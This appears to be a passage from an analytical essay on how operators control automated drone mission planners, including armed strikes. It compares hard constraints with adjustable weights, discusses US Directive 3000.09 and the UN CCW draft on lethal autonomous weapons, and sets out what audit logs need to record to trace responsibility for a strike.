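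The experts used the controls interchangeably. To direct the search to a southern valley, some added instructions to go inside it, one added an instruction to stay out of the northern valley, and another drew the northern valley as a no-fly area. All three were reasonable ways to express a preference for this task. But an operator who draws a no-fly area around a school almost certainly means a ban, and RINAO would still treat it as a preference.

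## When the assigned task is an attack

If the planner sends a drone to search the wrong valley, an operator who notices can call it back, and the mistake wastes only time and battery power. If the planner sends an armed drone against the wrong target, the operator has to intervene before the weapon strikes, because replanning cannot undo the damage.

A prohibition on an attack therefore has to hold at every replan. A planner that recomputes every three seconds does so 400 times in 20 minutes. Suppose each replan has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dropping the ban, perhaps because a radio message is lost. If these failures are independent, the probability that the ban holds all 400 times is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67 percent, so it would lapse at least once in about a third of 20-minute missions. Most lapses would do no harm, because no drone would be in range during those three seconds, but that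 is still too often for a ban to be reliable. A safer design would have software separate from the planner check the ban again just before a weapon is released.

Withdrawing one drone may not call off an attack either, because a planner that has to fill every task may send another, as with the medical team at task 2.

### Why weights alone may give too little control

There is a serious argument that operators who can change only the weights have too little control over an attack, and its claims are all partly right. One is that weights trade goals off against one another, when some prohibitions must not be traded for anything. Another is that the operator cannot foresee which targets a new weight will select.

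Targets are hard to foresee even in the small example. Suppose tasks 1, 2 and 3 are attacks on three targets and drone C has broken down, so a central optimizer can send A and B against only two of them.

| Exposure weight | Plan | Targets attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | A1 B2 | 1 and 2 |
| 1 to 2 | A2 B1 | 1 and 2 |
| Above 2 | A3 B1 | 1 and 3 |

An operator who wants to protect the drones raises the exposure weight from 0.25 to 1.5. The drones swap targets but still attack targets 1 and 2. The operator then raises the weight to 2.5, and the planner replaces target 2 with target 3 because the flight there is less exposed, not because anyone decided that target 3 was more important. The operator could not tell from the first adjustment that a second one would change which targets the drones attack.

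Even if the software warned the operator that any weight above 2 brings in target 3, the operator would not know what later replans would do. Suppose the weight stays at 1.5 and, before take-off, A's exposure on the way to target 2 rises from one point to two. The current plan now scores 14.5 and A3 B1 scores 13.5, so the planner switches to target 3. The problem comes from letting the planner choose targets by score, and it exists even if the operator never changes a setting.

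A large enough penalty can work like a ban. Suppose somebody protects target 3 by adding 3 to the score of any plan that attacks it. At an exposure weight of 2.5, this keeps target 3 out of the plan. At any weight above 5, the planner attacks target 3 anyway, because the reduction in exposure outweighs the penalty. A penalty of 1,000 would hold until the exposure weight passed 1,002, which no operator is likely to choose. Still, the strength of a penalty depends on every other number in the formula. A colleague who raises the exposure weight to save drones could lift the protection without knowing it exists, whereas a constraint would hold at any exposure weight.

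Some legal prohibitions clearly belong among the planner's constraints. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, prohibits targeting civilians or civilian objects with such weapons. But the draft also requires proportionality, which means that an attack is forbidden if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Someone has to weigh the two for each particular attack. A planner with a fixed weight for civilian harm would instead trade harm against advantage at the same rate for every target, and someone would have chosen that rate before knowing what the targets were.

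### Ranking targets inside hard limits

Defenders of adjustable weights can reply that weights can be combined with human decisions, so that a person selects the permitted targets, the planner uses weights to rank them, and a person approves each strike separately. If the operator in the example has selected only targets 1 and 2, no exposure weight can put target 3 in the plan. The weight then affects only which drone attacks which target, a problem well suited to software.

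This reply seems right to me as far as the choice of drones goes, but ranking can still have serious consequences.

With ten selected targets and two drones, the weights determine which eight targets are not attacked. If one of the eight is a rocket launcher aimed at a village, a ranking by flight time and exposure may be sensible but has left out the most important factor, the danger to the village. The operator can require the plan to include the launcher, but only after noticing that it is missing.

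The list of permitted targets can also go out of date. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A planner that still lists the bus as a target will attack civilians while satisfying every constraint. Permission to attack should therefore expire unless a person renews it. Expiry is also a sensible default for a lock on a search task, but it would be dangerous for a prohibition such as a ban on attacking a school, which should stay in force until a person lifts it.

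Separate approval is the weakest part of the reply. The three forbidden strikes in Clare's experiment happened even though a person had to approve every launch. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September raised similar doubts. They warned that human approval may not ensure control as AI does more to identify and recommend targets, because AI also leaves less time to intervene.

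Approval works better if it applies to a particular target. Suppose the operator approves "A's attack" while A is flying to target 2, and a replan then sends A to target 3. If the approval is attached to the drone, it carries over to a target nobody has examined, whereas an approval attached to target 2 lapses and A has to wait for a new decision. The planner would also have to be able to leave a drone idle, since otherwise it may have no allowed plan while the operator decides.

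The argument therefore succeeds against weights as the only control. It doesn't show that operators of armed drones should never have them.

### The US directive

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no numerical standard for what is appropriate and does not require a person to approve every strike.

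It is more specific about engagements, requiring a weapon system to complete each one within a time, area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intend. If the system can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. Operators also need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and an interface that shows the system's status and makes clear which actions are theirs and which are the system's.

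The directive distinguishes weapons by who selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention, even if an operator can override it. The directive does not mention direct reassignment, locks or weights.

The same change of weight can fall under different rules depending on what the operator selected beforehand. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon explicitly allows software to prioritise the selected targets and time the firing. If the operator has selected targets 1 and 2, a change of weight that reorders them should therefore leave the weapon in this category. If the operator has only authorised attacks on a certain model of tank, the same change could determine which tanks the drones attack,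 and the weapon would count as autonomous. Under the directive, a type of target is not a "specific target group", although a particular formation of tanks is.

A weapon's category affects how much review it needs. Most autonomous weapons require approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

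An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or targets change so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers them. An operator's adjustment within a range already tested probably would not require a new review. A new weight that led the weapon to attack a different kind of target might, but the directive gives no rule for deciding this.

These provisions date from January 2023 and may have changed since. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. US Senator Gallego (2026) responded by asking how the new version would prevent friendly-fire incidents. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the definitions because people routinely confuse categories such as semi-autonomous and operator-supervised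 weapons. CSIS goes further and describes what would be needed to treat the kill chain, the sequence of steps that leads to a strike, as a weapon system itself. That could matter for a planner that divides attacks among many weapons but is not part of any of them.

### The UN draft

The UN expert group has not produced binding rules. Its draft report of July 2026 contains elements for a possible treaty. The group's mandate was due to end that year, with a review conference in November. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate from the group's text.

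Paragraph 36 deals with human judgment and control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists its main components:

- A responsible chain of command oversees the weapon, so that a human can assess whether its use is lawful and ethical.
- Operational limits apply to matters such as the type of target, the time, the area, the scale and the number of engagements.
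- Only a human can change the target and mission parameters.
- People can deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

The operational limits resemble constraints, while the rule on parameters covers more kinds of intervention. An operator who names a new target changes a target parameter, and one who raises the exposure weight arguably changes a mission parameter. As Human Rights Watch summarises it, the rule concerns who makes the change and treats both methods alike.

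The draft could be much stricter about changes that no operator makes. In the example, a rise in exposure led the planner to switch from target 2 to target 3 by itself. If that counts as changing a target parameter, the draft would require a human decision, but the planner could switch freely among permitted targets if the parameter is the list of those targets. It is similarly unclear whether the draft would require a human decision when software learns new weights from an operator's corrections, because the operator never asked for a new weight.

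The ICRC also points to paragraph 32, which prohibits using these weapons where people cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as international humanitarian law requires. The paragraph does not mention weights, but a commander who could not tell which objects a new weight setting might expose to attack would have trouble meeting this requirement. A short list of checked targets would make it much easier to meet.

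The July draft omits a limit from earlier versions that would have restricted these weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC wants it restored because such objects are much less likely than a bus to be civilian when the weapon strikes. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Operators would not be able to adjust either constraint, whatever the mission.

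### What armed systems let operators do

These rules are hard to compare with practice. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Defense Department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have been reviewed under it.

The directive shows that operators' opportunities to intervene vary greatly between weapons. With some "fire and forget" munitions, the operator selects the target before launch, and the procedures for using the weapon must make it likely that the seeker finds only that target, so the operator's judgment comes almost entirely before launch. A supervised defensive system can select incoming objects by itself, but the operator must be able to stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Stopping an attack gives the operator less control than reassigning the weapon,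 because it does not necessarily tell the software what to do instead or prevent it from choosing the same target again.

Operators of the Ukrainian cargo drones described in the first section fly the last stretch manually. The same arrangement in an armed drone would let the operator look at the target after the planner's last change.

Commands in ordinary language would add the translation errors described in the previous section. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that the Defense Department is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model within autonomous weapon systems. It also quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying such models are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. A model that only translates an operator's order has a smaller role, but if it turns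 a ban on attacking a building into a penalty for doing so, the planner may still attack the building.

### Who caused the assignment?

When an operator orders drone A to attack target 3, a log with the operator's name, the time and the order shows where the assignment came from. If the operator changes the planner's weights instead, the log may show only that somebody raised a weight from 1.5 to 2.5. To find out whether this caused the attack on target 3, an investigator has to rerun the planner with the old weight and the same data.

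One rerun may not be enough. Suppose A's exposure on the way to target 2 rose from one point to two just as the operator raised the weight. The table shows which targets the planner selects in each case.

| | A's exposure stays at 1 | A's exposure rises to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight stays at 1.5 | Targets 1 and 2 | Targets 1 and 3 |
| Weight rises to 2.5 | Targets 1 and 3 | Targets 1 and 3 |

The planner still selects target 3 if the investigator restores only the old weight or only the old exposure figure, because either change was sufficient by itself. Testing the changes separately therefore makes it seem that neither the operator nor the new data made a difference. The planner selects target 2 again only when the investigator restores both old values. If the log omitted one change, the investigator would attribute the new selection entirely to the other.

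The US directive requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain, and the ICRC describes a similar traceability requirement in paragraph 39(c) of the UN draft. Engineers still have to work out what to record. For an assignment that follows a change of weights, the record would need to include at least the following.

| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
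| Data | Flight times, exposure and target information at each replan, with their sources and times |
| Settings | All weights, constraints and permitted targets, with who set each one and when |
| Method | Software version and the rule for breaking ties; in an auction, each vehicle's bids and the messages it received |
| Expectation | The operator's reason for the change and any preview on the screen |
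| Approval | Who approved which target, what they saw and how long they had |

An investigator needs to know the planner's method, because a rerun with a different method can produce a different plan from the same numbers. With all three drones working, A2 B1 C3 and A3 B2 C1 always tie, so an investigator who doesn't know how the planner breaks ties can't tell which one it would have chosen. An auction is harder to reconstruct, because a lost message can change the winner and there may be no single vehicle that holds the full history.

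Even a complete record shows only what caused the assignment, not who is responsible for it. The operator may have raised the weight to protect the drones, relying on a preview that didn't mention target 3. Someone else may have put target 3 on the permitted list, and a third person may have approved the strike. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) notes that the UN text rules out transferring responsibility to machines, but that rule leaves open how to divide responsibility among the three people. A commander could settle much of this before the mission by making one person answerable for the list, another for the settings and another for each approval.

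If the software learned the new weight from earlier corrections, the logged settings also need to include those corrections. Otherwise the log would not link the change to any person. An operator who swapped two drones last week to get a camera to the right place may not know that the swap helped select today's target.
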